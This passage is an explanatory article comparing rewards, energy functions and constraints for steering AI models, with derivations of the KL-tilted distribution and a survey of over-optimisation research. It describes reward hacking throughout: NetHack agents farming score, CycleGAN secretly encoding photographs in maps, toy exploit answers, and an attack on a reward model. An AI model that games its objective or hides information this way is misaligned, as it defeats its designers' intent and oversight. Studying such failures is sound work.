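# Specifying desired behaviour as an energy landscape rather than a reward

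## How an energy function relates to a reward and to a constraint

Designers of an AI system have to state what they want in a form that a computer can act on. The most familiar form is a reward, a number that is high for wanted outputs and that training or search increases. An energy function also gives each possible output a number, but the number is low for outputs that fit what the designers want and high for the rest. A constraint is a requirement that an output either meets or fails to meet, with no credit for exceeding it. Many systems combine these forms. For example, a robot's planning program may look for the shortest path to a destination among the paths that avoid the furniture.

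An output can do well on a reward, an energy function or a constraint and still be something nobody wanted. A casual comparison of two systems can't show whether this happens less often with energies or constraints than with rewards, because the systems usually differ in two other ways as well. One is the procedure that uses the objective, which may search for the single best output, sample outputs at random with a preference for good ones, or stop once an output is good enough. The other is the reference distribution, meaning the original, unsteered model's outputs and their probabilities, which many methods use to keep a system near familiar outputs. We can separate these effects with a little mathematics.

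### Proxies and specification gaming

The score that a system receives is almost always a proxy for the true objective, which is what the designers want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine-learning researchers, illustrates why with NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. A player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Software can easily detect a win, but learning agents win so rarely that a reward for winning alone gives them nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly use the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold and descends. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there.

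Specification gaming is the general name for scoring well on the objective as written while missing what the designers intended. Many authors, including Dharna and colleagues, also call it reward hacking. Over-optimisation is a related pattern, in which more optimisation raises the proxy while the true objective falls. Optimising the NetHack score a little probably does make agents play better, which is why people use it, but problems arise when it is optimised further.

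Reward hacking can also occur outside reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, report a clear example in CycleGAN, a method for translating one kind of image into another. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turns photographs into maps, and a second turns maps into photographs. Training involves no reward and no trial and error in an environment; it adjusts both networks to reduce a loss, a number that measures error. Part of the loss comes from two further networks that check whether each output looks like a real map or photograph. The rest, the cycle-consistency loss, measures how much a photograph changes when it is turned into a map and back, and does the same for maps. The designers hoped that a low loss would mean that the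 map captured the content of the photograph.

The photographs reconstructed from the maps were suspiciously accurate. One original photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The map made from it showed solid grey there, yet the reconstructed photograph had all the dots in the right places. When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast of such maps, they found a faint, fine-grained signal in the apparently empty regions. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 spoiled the reconstruction almost as badly as any noise could, and so did ordinary JPEG compression. The networks had, in effect, learned to store the photograph in the map. Many photographs, with different rooftops and trees, share one map, so a map's visible content can't hold enough information to reconstruct each photograph perfectly. The loss could fall as far as it did only if the missing details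 were encoded some other way.

The cycle-consistency loss was already like an energy, in that it was low for wanted outcomes, and minimising it produced quite elaborate gaming. Dharna and colleagues conclude from the case that any system that maximises an objective can end up this way. A single anecdote cannot show how often this happens outside reinforcement learning, but it does show that changing the sign of an objective is not enough to prevent gaming.

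### Where the energy view comes from

The vocabulary comes from physics. In 1868 Ludwig Boltzmann worked out that, in a system at a given temperature, the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature. Nearly all the probability is on the lowest-energy states when the system is cold, and it spreads to other states as the system heats up.

Machine-learning researchers took up the formula in the 1980s. A Hopfield network is a set of connected two-state units. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) explains that the network has a single overall energy whenever the connections are symmetric. If the units switch at random according to a suitable rule, the network visits its states with exactly Boltzmann's probabilities and is called a Boltzmann machine. By then the energy was a number computed from the network's state, unrelated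 to heat or motion.

The modern usage owes much to *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006), which treats energy as a measure of compatibility between an input and a possible answer. Given a photograph of a dog, a good energy function assigns a low number to the label "animal" and higher numbers to "truck" and "airplane", and the model answers with the label of lowest energy. The tutorial distinguishes this energy from the loss, which training minimises to find a good energy function. By that standard, CycleGAN's networks minimised a loss, although the score has the same shape. LeCun's later design for an agent that plans by minimising a cost uses the same idea of answering by search.

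### From reward to energy to probability

Converting a reward into an energy takes a change of sign:

E(x) = −r(x)

Here x is an output and r(x) is its reward. The output with the highest reward now has the lowest energy, and the order of preference among outputs is unchanged. Dai and Du follow the same convention when they build planning problems from several energies, adding costs to the total and subtracting rewards.

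To get from energies to probabilities, Boltzmann's formula serves again:

P(x) = exp(−E(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(−E(y)/β)

The exponential gives every output a positive weight, larger when the energy is lower. Z, the normalising sum, adds up the weights of all possible outputs y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities total one. The temperature β sets how strongly the energies shape the result. At a high β the outputs have similar weights; as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the output of lowest energy. (LeCun and colleagues, like several later authors, write β for the inverse of this quantity, so their high values correspond to low ones here.)

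Adding the same amount to every energy leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every weight and Z by the same factor, which cancels. Doubling every energy, however, has the same effect as halving the temperature, so the size of an energy means little until β is fixed. LeCun and colleagues warn that energies come in arbitrary units, so the scales of two separately trained energies may not match when an engineer adds them together. An energy for politeness that ranges over hundreds will outweigh an energy for accuracy that ranges over ones.

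The normalising sum, Z, is the hard part to compute. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers that are 100 pieces long, and Z has a term for each. In their tutorial slides, LeCun and colleagues summarised the difficulty as "There are too many bad answers!" For images, where the outputs are continuous, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no formula.

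Much of the work in this field goes into avoiding computing Z. Finding the lowest-energy output doesn't require Z, and neither does comparing two outputs, because Z cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) proposes small changes to an output and uses only this ratio to decide whether to accept each one, so that the chain converges to the chosen distribution.

### Constraints as very high energies

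A constraint can be written as a step function that assigns an energy of 0 to outputs that meet the requirement and some large number C to all others. As C grows without limit, the weight exp(−C/β) of a forbidden output approaches 0 at any temperature β, so a hard constraint amounts to infinite energy on every output it rules out. Dai and Du show that adding two such energies then works like the word "and", because the sum is 0 only for outputs that satisfy both requirements.

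A finite C is a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. Suppose C is 4, so breaking a rule adds 4 to the energy, but doing so also raises the reward by 5. The total energy is then lower with the rule broken, and a procedure that minimises the total will break the rule. A penalty is equivalent to a constraint only when C exceeds any reward that could be gained by breaking the rule.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives a small example of a hard constraint on a language model that must never curse. The constraint multiplies the model's original probability for each text by 1 if the text is clean and by 0 if it contains a curse, then rescales the results so that they total one. The resulting model never curses, and all clean texts keep their probabilities relative to each other. This guarantee covers only the curses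 that the check detects. If the check uses a list of words, a curse with a digit in place of a letter counts as clean, so a constraint can be a proxy too.

Converting a graded reward into a constraint discards information. Someone has to choose a threshold, and every output that reaches it then counts as equally acceptable. Losing that information has a benefit, because it removes any gain from pushing the score to extremes.

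### The tilted distribution

The curse-word example started from an existing model and changed it as little as the requirement allowed. Graded rewards have a counterpart to this, and much of the practical work on steering language and image models builds on it. The designer asks for a new distribution q over outputs that earns a high average reward without moving far from the reference distribution p. The usual measure of the distance is the KL divergence:

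KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x)/p(x) )

In words, draw outputs from q, note how many times likelier q makes each of them than p does, and average the logarithms. The result is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. The quantity to maximise is then

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β KL(q‖p)

where β says how much reward a given amount of departure must bring in. Without the KL term the answer would be trivial. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best q would put all its probability on the top-scoring output, or share it among the outputs tied for the top. They call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a flawless reward, since a model that gives the single best answer every time has still lost the variety that its users may want. So loss of variety is not in itself a sign of gaming, although the two often turn up together.

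With the KL term, a few lines of algebra give the exact optimum. The steps follow the appendix of Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a method for fine-tuning language models on human preferences. Begin by writing both terms under one sum:

J(q) = Σ q(x) [ r(x) − β log( q(x)/p(x) ) ]

Take out a factor of −β and move the reward inside the logarithm, using the fact that r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β):

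J(q) = −β Σ q(x) log( q(x) / [ p(x) exp(r(x)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets is positive for every output that p can produce, but it does not total one. Dividing it by its own sum gives a proper distribution, the tilted distribution T:

T(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Now put Z times T(x) in place of the square brackets. The logarithm of Z comes out as a constant and what remains is another KL divergence:

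J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖T)

Z depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on q, so changing q can raise J only by lowering KL(q‖T). This divergence is zero, its minimum, only when q equals T, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum.

Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, read this result as showing that the reward and energy descriptions are equivalent, with the reward acting as negative energy and the reference model supplying the starting weights. They stress that the result follows from the objective and holds for every training algorithm that pursues that objective. A real training run may still not reach T, because a network of limited size may be unable to represent it or training may stop well short of it.

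The reference can even disappear into the energy. The weight p(x) exp(r(x)/β) equals exp(−E′(x)/β) for the combined energy

E′(x) = −r(x) − β log p(x)

whose last term is large for outputs that the original model would hardly ever produce. Dai and Du describe the two ways of writing the model as equivalent, with the explicit reference more convenient when a good one is at hand. The conversion also works backwards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference gives every answer some probability, any model that does the same is the optimum for the reward β log( q(x)/p(x) ), and that adding a constant to that reward alters nothing. One can thus describe the same fine-tuned model as maximising a penalised reward, as sampling from an energy, or as updating the reference in the light of evidence, which is the reading Korbak and colleagues prefer. They go on to argue that reinforcement learning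 is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. Their case has force as an account of why the KL term belongs in the objective. It cannot be a case about which outputs result, because the optimum is identical under either description.

### Three things to do with one energy

An energy function needs a separate procedure to produce an output from it. In 2006, LeCun and colleagues sorted the main procedures by what the user needs from the model. A robot that must steer left or right needs only the action with the lowest energy, so the exact energies of the other actions don't matter as long as they are higher. A face detector compares an image's energy with a threshold and accepts the image as a face if its energy is lower. A system that passes its results to a person or another program may need a full probability distribution. LeCun and colleagues advise against computing one unless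 the application requires it, because the normalizing constant Z is hard to compute.

For steering the robot, training only has to get the lowest-energy regions of the landscape right. Sampling also draws from higher-energy regions, so errors there affect the output even though they wouldn't affect the robot.

In recent work on generative models, the choice is usually between maximising the reward and sampling from the tilted distribution. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) write in *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* that methods which maximise the reward often over-optimise severely, meaning that samples lose quality and variety. They say that sampling from the tilted distribution reduces the problem because the reference acts as an anchor. How well the anchor works depends on the numerical values involved, as a toy case can show.

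Suppose a language model can give only three answers to a question: a good one, a mediocre one, and an exploit, which the scoring program rates highly by mistake. The original model gives them with probabilities 0.3, 0.699 and 0.001. Their proxy scores are 5, 3 and 10, but the designers would value them at 5, 3 and 0. The proxy is therefore exactly right about the two ordinary answers and badly wrong about the exploit, which the original model gives about once in a thousand tries.

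| Procedure | Good | Mediocre | Exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no steering | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Maximise the score | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| Sample the tilted distribution, β = 2 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 2.1% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Sample the tilted distribution, β = 1 | 55.2% | 17.4% | 27.3% | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Sample the tilted distribution, β = 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 98.6% | 9.9 | 0.1 |
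| Sample without the reference, β = 2 | 7.4% | 2.7% | 89.9% | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Draw from the original model until the score is at least 5 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Draw from the original model until the score is at least 9 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | 0 |

The table would be the same if the designers had written an energy. The three answers would have energies of −5, −3 and −10, or 5, 7 and 0 if ten is added to each to avoid negative numbers. Maximising the score and minimising the energy both select the exploit, and the percentages in each sampling row stay the same.

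Temperature, by contrast, moves the results from nearly harmless to nearly hopeless. At β = 2 the exploit's share is

0.001 × e⁵ / (0.3 × e^2.5 + 0.699 × e^1.5 + 0.001 × e⁵) = 0.148 / 6.936

or about 2%. The comparison between the exploit and the good answer is simpler still, because Z drops out. The reference makes the exploit 300 times less likely than the good answer. Its five extra points of score multiply its weight by about 12 at β = 2, by 148 at β = 1 and by 22,000 at β = 0.5. The exploit overtakes the good answer once β falls below about 0.88. Over-optimisation is visible in the last two columns of the tilted rows: as β falls, the average proxy score climbs from 4.2 to 6.0 to 9.9, while the true value, after a modest gain over the original model, drops from 4.0 to 3.3 to 0.1.

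Removing the reference while keeping β at 2 raises the exploit's share from 2% to 90%. Both cases use sampling, with the same temperature and scores, so randomness alone offers little protection. Most of what Lee and colleagues attribute to sampling comes from the reference.

At β = 2, the combined energy E′ is about −2.6 for the good answer, −2.3 for the mediocre one and +3.8 for the exploit, which has gone from the lowest energy of the three to the highest. Minimising E′ therefore picks the good answer. It also does so at β = 1, where sampling from the tilted distribution would produce the exploit more than a quarter of the time. Optimising can thus be safer than sampling, provided that the objective includes the reference. This is not a reliable method in general, because a language model's single most probable output is often of poor quality, as Korbak and colleagues note.

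With a threshold of 5, the procedure rejects mediocre answers and keeps the first acceptable one, which is the exploit about once in 300 times. With a threshold of 9, only the exploit can pass, so the procedure keeps drawing until it appears, which takes a thousand tries on average. In general, if the threshold is higher than any good answer can score, only answers that exploit errors in the proxy can pass. The result also depends on the reference. If it proposed all three answers equally often, the procedure would keep the exploit half the time with a threshold of 5.

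A threshold does remove sensitivity to how wrong the proxy is. Raising the exploit's score from 10 to 20 increases its share under the tilted distribution at β = 2 from 2% to 76%. With a threshold of 5, its share stays at 0.3%, even if the score rises to a million. The problem of heavy-tailed errors in fine-tuning is whether proxies in practice make such enormous mistakes often enough to defeat a KL penalty. Best-of-n, the popular shortcut of drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, uses n in place of a temperature.

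In practice, a sampler can miss an exploit that dominates the tilted distribution. Z for that distribution is the average of exp(r/β) over outputs of the original model, so one might estimate it by drawing, say, 100 answers. At β = 0.5 almost 99% of Z comes from the exploit, but 100 draws will miss it nine times out of ten. The estimate is then roughly 70 times too small, and a sampler that works only with those 100 answers will return good ones almost every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that a steered model can fail because its designers chose the wrong target distribution or because the method approximates the target badly. Here the bad approximation hides the wrong target. An evaluation of such a sampler would not reveal the problem, and the exploit would appear when someone gave the sampler more computing power.

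All these figures depend on the invented probability of 0.001. If the original model gave the exploit 5% of the time, with the added probability taken from the mediocre answer, sampling at β = 2 would produce the exploit 53% of the time, and a threshold of 5 would let it through 14% of the time. The more rarely the original model does the unwanted thing, the more an anchor helps, but designers can't directly measure how rare an exploit is if nobody has discovered it yet.

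## Language-model fine-tuning with a penalty for leaving the original model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a very common way to fine-tune language models, and the tilted distribution is its target. Developers begin with a model that has learned from example answers to follow instructions. They sample pairs of answers from it and ask people which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, on these comparisons to give the preferred answers higher scores. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximise the score of its answers minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the model they began with.

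The reward model usually scores only the finished answer, while the training program applies the penalty to every token (a word or part of a word). According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty for a token is β times its log-probability under the new model minus its log-probability under the original. If the new model chooses a token with probability 0.5 and the original would have chosen it with probability 0.05, the penalty is β log 10, or about 2.3β. Adding up the penalties over each answer and averaging over many answers gives β times the KL divergence.

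The penalty helps keep answers fluent and varied. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it is also meant to keep the language model's answers close to those the reward model learned from. The reward model's scores for very different answers are little better than guesses.

### Inference instead of maximisation

Korbak and colleagues are mainly concerned with fluency and variety. They cite evidence that, in practice, training without the penalty moves models towards the collapse predicted mathematically. In translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation, researchers who trained on reward alone got less fluent, more repetitive models.

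Their alternative to reward maximisation is Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities in light of evidence. It multiplies each prior probability by a factor for how well it fits the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to one. Here the original model supplies the prior, the factor is exp(r/β), and the tilted distribution is the result, called the posterior. When β is high, the reward counts as weak evidence. Training then brings the network as close as it can to the posterior, which statisticians call variational inference.

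Since the two descriptions have the same optimum, Korbak and colleagues defend their preference by comparing training methods. Maximising reward without a divergence term makes models degenerate, whereas generative distributional control, which minimises a divergence from a target distribution, gets results comparable to RLHF. This method averages over the target's outputs instead of the trained model's, so it can't be rewritten as maximising an expected reward. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it approaches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

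This is decent evidence that the target matters more than the reinforcement learning. However, both of the successful methods build their target from the original model, so the comparison fits equally well with the simpler explanation that anchoring to that model accounts for most of their success. The comparison also provides little evidence about specification gaming, because Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given. They acknowledge that language models can exploit its errors. If a reward model overrates an answer, Bayesian updating makes that answer more likely too.

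The penalty also doesn't guarantee variety. If one approach to a problem makes up 1% of the original model's answers and its reward exceeds that of every alternative by at least 10β, a bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) implies that this approach makes up more than 99% of the tilted distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to the expected-reward objective itself. By that account, the KL term only counters the collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully.

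The Bayesian reading is useful in practice because it treats filtering a model's answers and fine-tuning its weights as two ways to approximate the same posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for agents whose weights cannot be accessed.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the formula for the tilted distribution in reverse. It treats a model q as the optimum for the reward β log( q(x)/p(x) ) plus a constant for each prompt. In the usual statistical model of human comparisons, the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. For two answers to the same prompt, the constant, which contains the normalising sum Z, therefore cancels. Developers can then adjust q directly until its implied rewards fit the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.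 The implied reward is still a proxy because it comes from the same limited set of human judgements.

### Measuring over-optimisation

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models, both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and checked the results with the gold model.

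In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas described the gold score well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is not the temperature.) For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a greater distance.

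Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). The formula then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula is less certain, and they note that it probably fails close to the starting point.

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their runs. When they varied it, a stronger penalty gave a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but no measurable improvement in the gold score. The runs followed the same gold curve but settled at an earlier point on it, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) nevertheless concludes more generally that explicit penalties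 often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

The experiment casts doubt on whether the penalty helps in any way other than by limiting the distance from the original model. It does not show that staying close to the original model is useless, because a run that starts from that model and stops early also stays close to it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model, and judged quality by GPT-4's preferences. These methods still over-optimised, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results.

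The closest recent re-test is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). Its gold model has 70 billion parameters and its proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, then applied best-of-n and, separately, reweighted the answers to approximate the tilted distribution. Under both procedures, the best achievable gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well.

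In Aouad and colleagues' idealised model, the KL divergence that developers can usefully allow also grows with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats. This suggests that collecting more data reduces over-optimisation slowly, although Aouad and colleagues trained no language models on the proxy and used no human labels.

Reweighting existing answers leaves out the training process, which can matter a lot. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares ways of relaxing the penalty over several rounds of training. One keeps the original model as the reference but lowers the temperature to β/i in round i. Another keeps β fixed and makes the latest model the new reference after each round. If every round reached its optimum, the two would have identical targets,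 because tilting i times by exp(r/β) is the same as tilting once by exp(ir/β). In practice, weakening the penalty gave higher gold reward than keeping it fixed, and resetting the reference gave the highest of the three. The proposed explanation is that a reset keeps the model near the good answers it has already found. So the tilted distribution doesn't by itself determine how much reward hacking a real run produces.

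### A Gaussian example

A small calculation shows how much of the optimisation an imperfect score can waste, even when nothing dramatic goes wrong. Suppose that the proxy score of an answer is its true value plus an error:

r = v + ε

Among the original model's answers, v is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The error ε is independent of v and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 3. The proxy therefore has variance 4.

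Multiplying a normal distribution with variance σ² by exp(r/β) moves its mean up by σ²/β and leaves its shape alone. At β = 1, the average proxy score rises by 4. To find the true gain, split the weight into two factors:

exp(v + ε) = exp(v) × exp(ε)

Because v and ε are independent, each factor shifts only its own variable, raising that variable's mean by its variance. Mean true value rises by 1 and mean error by 3. The KL divergence between a normal distribution and a shifted copy of it is the square of the shift divided by twice the variance, which here is 4²/(2 × 4) = 2 nats. The improvement in true value accounts for 0.5 nats of this, and the increase in error accounts for the other 1.5.

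With a perfect score, the same 2 nats would have raised true value by 2, so the error has halved the benefit but hasn't reversed it. At β = 0.5, the proxy rises by 8 and true value by 2, with a divergence of 8 nats from the original model. In general, true value rises by 1/β and the divergence is 2/β², so weakening the penalty always raises true value, but by less for each additional nat.

In this example, tilting a normally distributed score is enough to make the proxy gain proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Other researchers had seen roughly this relationship in RLHF runs, and Korbak and colleagues list it as something the Bayesian perspective had yet to explain.

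Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) give a more general formula for the true gain from small departures from the original distribution in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. The gain is approximately A√K + BK, where K is the KL divergence and A is √2 times the covariance of true value and proxy, divided by the proxy's standard deviation. In the Gaussian example, B is zero and A is √2 × 1/2, so 2 nats give a gain of exactly 1, as before. If v and ε had a covariance of −1 instead of 0, A would be zero and optimising the proxy would produce no true gain.

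Choi and colleagues tested their formula on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, for divergences of up to 0.1 nats. It predicted the gains better than a formula without the BK term. When they trained models with DPO and scored them with a reward model, the gain was only about half what ideal tilting would give at the same KL divergence.

The Gaussian example is an incomplete explanation, because its true value never falls. Gao and colleagues note that, in their own results, independent, well-behaved noise explains why gold scores rise more slowly than proxy scores, but not why gold scores eventually drop. They suspect that the drop comes from answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model trained on examples in which longer answers were better may also give higher scores to answers so long that the extra length doesn't improve them.

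### When the errors have heavy tails

Occasional enormous errors may cause worse failures. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the outcome can depend on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly large errors become rare. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Many quantities in finance are heavy-tailed, unlike normally distributed quantities.

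If true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the average true value under the optimal policy grows without bound as β approaches zero. The Gaussian example is a case of this theorem.

With a heavy-tailed proxy, however, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model. The proof uses policies that raise the total probability of outputs scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs contribute at least about c to the average reward, however large t is, while the KL divergence tends to zero as t grows.

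For example, suppose that an output's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs and average 1,500. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises the average score by 15, with a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.15 nats. Errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ outputs. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 outputs also raises the average by 15, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with the same variance, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of 150 nats.

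If true value is light-tailed, a policy's average true value must approach the original model's as its KL divergence from that model approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call the combination of unlimited proxy reward and no gain in true value "catastrophic Goodhart".

The tilted distribution is also undefined in this situation. Its normalising sum Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's outputs, and with a heavy-tailed reward this average is infinite at every β, because the exponential grows faster than the tail shrinks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the identity between the penalised objective and the distance to the tilted target only for a finite Z. When Z is infinite, the penalised objective has no maximum, and the posterior in the Bayesian reading does not exist.

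A language model with a limited answer length has finitely many possible outputs, so its scores have a maximum and Z is finite. Kwa and colleagues reply that the theory still applies in practice if the scores are heavy-tailed up to a large enough value. The tilted distribution then exists, but at ordinary temperatures the most extreme errors can account for nearly all of its probability.

Kwa and colleagues show that accepting any output that scores above a threshold, instead of maximising the average score, can fail in the same way. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted outputs returns to that of the original model. Their theorem assumes that error and true value are independent, that the error's tail is heavy in a slightly stronger sense, and that true value has a much lighter tail. If the error's tail is light enough, the average true value instead grows without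 limit.

This happens because an extremely high proxy score, which is the sum of true value and error, almost always comes from an extreme error and an ordinary true value. Suppose true value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error distribution is the same as in the previous example. Outputs with a proxy score of at least 2 then have an average true value of about 1, compared with 0 for all outputs. Raising the threshold to 10 reduces that average to 0.3, and raising it to 100 reduces it to 0.03, which removes nearly all of the gain.

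This doesn't prove that real training would find the catastrophic policies. Kwa and colleagues point out that these are one family among many high-scoring policies, and that the result depends on how training proceeds. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed value. That cap also limits the true gain, but the proxy can keep rising if the model makes its exploits more extreme without making them more frequent. A bounded reward would rule out the catastrophe, but it would also ignore real differences beyond the bound.

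### Evidence from actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and the scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was harder to classify, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a language model's answers.

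Sampling reveals little about events rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and Llama was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by over 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A catastrophic result would require a large gain from a small divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

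Errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value should never make true value fall, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true value, although the reward models in the earlier study may also have had heavier-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues assume independence in the theorems that rule out such a fall and in their result that thresholds fail under heavy tails, but not in their theorem on unlimited proxy reward.

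Kwa and colleagues give an example to show how easily the reassuring result for thresholds fails. True value is again normal with variance 1. The proxy is exactly right about outputs whose true value is below −1 or above 1, but for the mediocre ones in between it has a normal error with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of true value, and its tails are light. Outputs with a proxy score of at least 1 have an average true value of 0.74, but at a threshold of 3 the average is only 0.34, because most of the outputs that pass are mediocre ones with large positive errors. As the threshold rises further, the average eventually climbs back towards 1, rather than going to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the mediocre outputs need slightly smaller errors to pass. Their point still holds, because with independent errors the average would have grown without limit.

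*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar warning about proxies that mix a true signal with a spurious one. In a simple example, RLHF lowers the rate of truly acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive during training.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested whether heavy tails do harm in an actual training run. They created heavy tails by raising the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of the answers but stretches the extremes. They then fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters and used a stronger reward model as the judge. Under a KL penalty, the judge's score rose and then collapsed while the proxy score kept rising. The change would not have affected best-of-n,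 which uses only the ranking.

In a second experiment, the heavy tails arose without any such transformation. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack a reward model with sequences of tokens that need not make sense as text. Under the KL penalty, the score from the attacked reward model kept rising after the score from a separate reward model had begun to fall. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the first experiment, though an attack that searches for nonsense is still very different from ordinary fine-tuning.

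Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises making a very rare output common much more heavily. In the earlier numerical example, raising the one-in-a-billion outputs to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of 11.5 nats. For the one-in-10¹⁸ outputs, the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats while the Rényi divergence rises to 18.4. In both experiments, the judge's score under Rényi penalties generally rose and levelled off instead of collapsing. Some of the improvement may simply reflect a stronger penalty, because Zhang and colleagues used the same β throughout and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence.

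*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward errors are limited in size. It leaves heavy-tailed errors to future work.

A guarantee that drops the independence assumption is available for a related penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that proxy and true reward have a known correlation c on the original policy's behaviour. They measure departures with the chi-squared divergence, χ², the average squared difference between q(x)/p(x) and 1 over the reference distribution. If the average proxy score rises by g, the true gain is at least

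c g − √(1 − c²) × √(χ² − g²)

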